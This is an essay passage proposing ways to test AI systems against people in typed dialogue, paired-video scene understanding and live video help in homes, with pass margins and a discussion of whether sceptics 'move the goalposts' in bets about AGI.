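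The dialogue test does not require the machine to pose as a person, so a model need not lie about being a machine or conceal unusual abilities. The organisers train 300 examiners for a day in the known weaknesses of language models. Each examiner then holds two hour-long typed conversations, one with the machine and one with a human volunteer, who may not use AI. Each examiner is given a different volunteer. The examiners choose the subjects, bring up at least one event from that week, and earn a bonus for each serious fault they provoke in either partner.

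An editor then removes statements about who is speaking from every transcript, and three markers read the results. A conversation fails if at least two markers find the same fault from a published list, such as a contradiction, an ignored correction or a guess where a question was needed. The markers may still recognise the machine's style, so the list has to define faults narrowly. To check that the examiners can find faults, the organisers add 60 conversations with a version of the model that receives only the last two messages. If fewer than half of those fail, the test is void.

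For scene understanding, film crews make 700 pairs of short, unpublished clips. The two clips in a pair show the same people and objects, but what happens has a different cause in each, as in the example of the woman who drops her shopping. The system answers the same question about both clips, such as "Why is the shopping on the floor?", and earns credit only if both answers are correct.

The machine treats each clip as a fresh task. For each pair, one adult from a pool of 140 watches the two clips a week apart, mixed in with many others, and answers under the same time limit as the machine. Reviewers may discard a question because people disagree about the answer, but never because of how well models answer it. If the machine gets more than 5 per cent of pairs right without seeing the clips, the test is void. Given GPT-6 Astra's results on Guo and colleagues' questions, the models of late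 2026 would very probably fail.

The joint test takes place in 300 homes that the developer has never seen. A resident spends half an hour on a live video call with the machine, carrying a phone from room to room while doing a household job, such as finding a leak or cooking with whatever is in the cupboard. The resident also does a similar job with a human helper on the same kind of call, and the order of the two calls is random. Each session includes ten checks from a sealed list. For example, the resident might pause mid-sentence, move a mug while the camera points elsewhere, or ask for "the other one" when there are three. Observers score the checks, note any dangerous advice, and can stop a session before anyone acts on it.

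Another 30 sessions with the camera covered would show how many of the visual checks the machine can pass from speech alone. Passing more than a fifth of them would void the result. The main test would take 50 weeks at six homes a week.

| Test | Largest shortfall allowed | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 10 percentage points | People fail in 60 of 300 conversations and the machine in no more than 73 |
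| Scene understanding | 5 points | People get 630 of 700 pairs right and the machine at least 615 |
| Live video and speech | 5 points | The machine's average is no more than about 3 points below the human helpers', and it gives no dangerous advice |

The examples are stricter than the margins because they allow for sampling error at 95 per cent confidence. The last one assumes that the gap between machine and helper varies between homes with a standard deviation of 20 points. A machine exactly as good as people would pass either of the first two tests about nine times in ten. In the third, 300 sessions without dangerous advice would show that the rate of such advice is below 1 per cent per session. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would require ten times as many homes.

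### Moving the goalposts

Some people expect sceptics to reject any test once a machine passes it. The consultancy Forrester makes this charge against Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, complaining that he helped develop one definition of AGI and then turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* gives the sceptics' reply that other people have weakened the term.

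The record partly supports each side. Marcus's film test has hardly changed since 2014, and he and Brundage agreed on the ten tasks well before GPT-6 Astra existed. But the wider standard that includes the film test rose. A system that could understand films and novels and write long programs without bugs would have met the 2022 terms. Under the 2024 terms, it would have to complete five more tasks, including at least two from a group that contains Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. That standard is reasonable for a bet about general intelligence, but not for one about understanding a film.

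Sceptics are sometimes right to want a new test. Davis and Morgenstern no longer think their Winograd Schema Challenge measured common sense, but they accept that machines solved it. Anyone should be able to propose a harder test, as long as they still accept the result of the old one.

Both sides could commit to that rule by signing the criteria before the test, with a named referee and a narrow list of reasons for changing them, as Kurzweil and Kapor did. If the machine passed, a sceptic who had signed could still use Block's argument about a machine with a list of replies to deny that it was intelligent, but would have to accept that it can hold an hour's conversation about as reliably as a person. If it failed, the developer would have to accept that it had not shown this ability.
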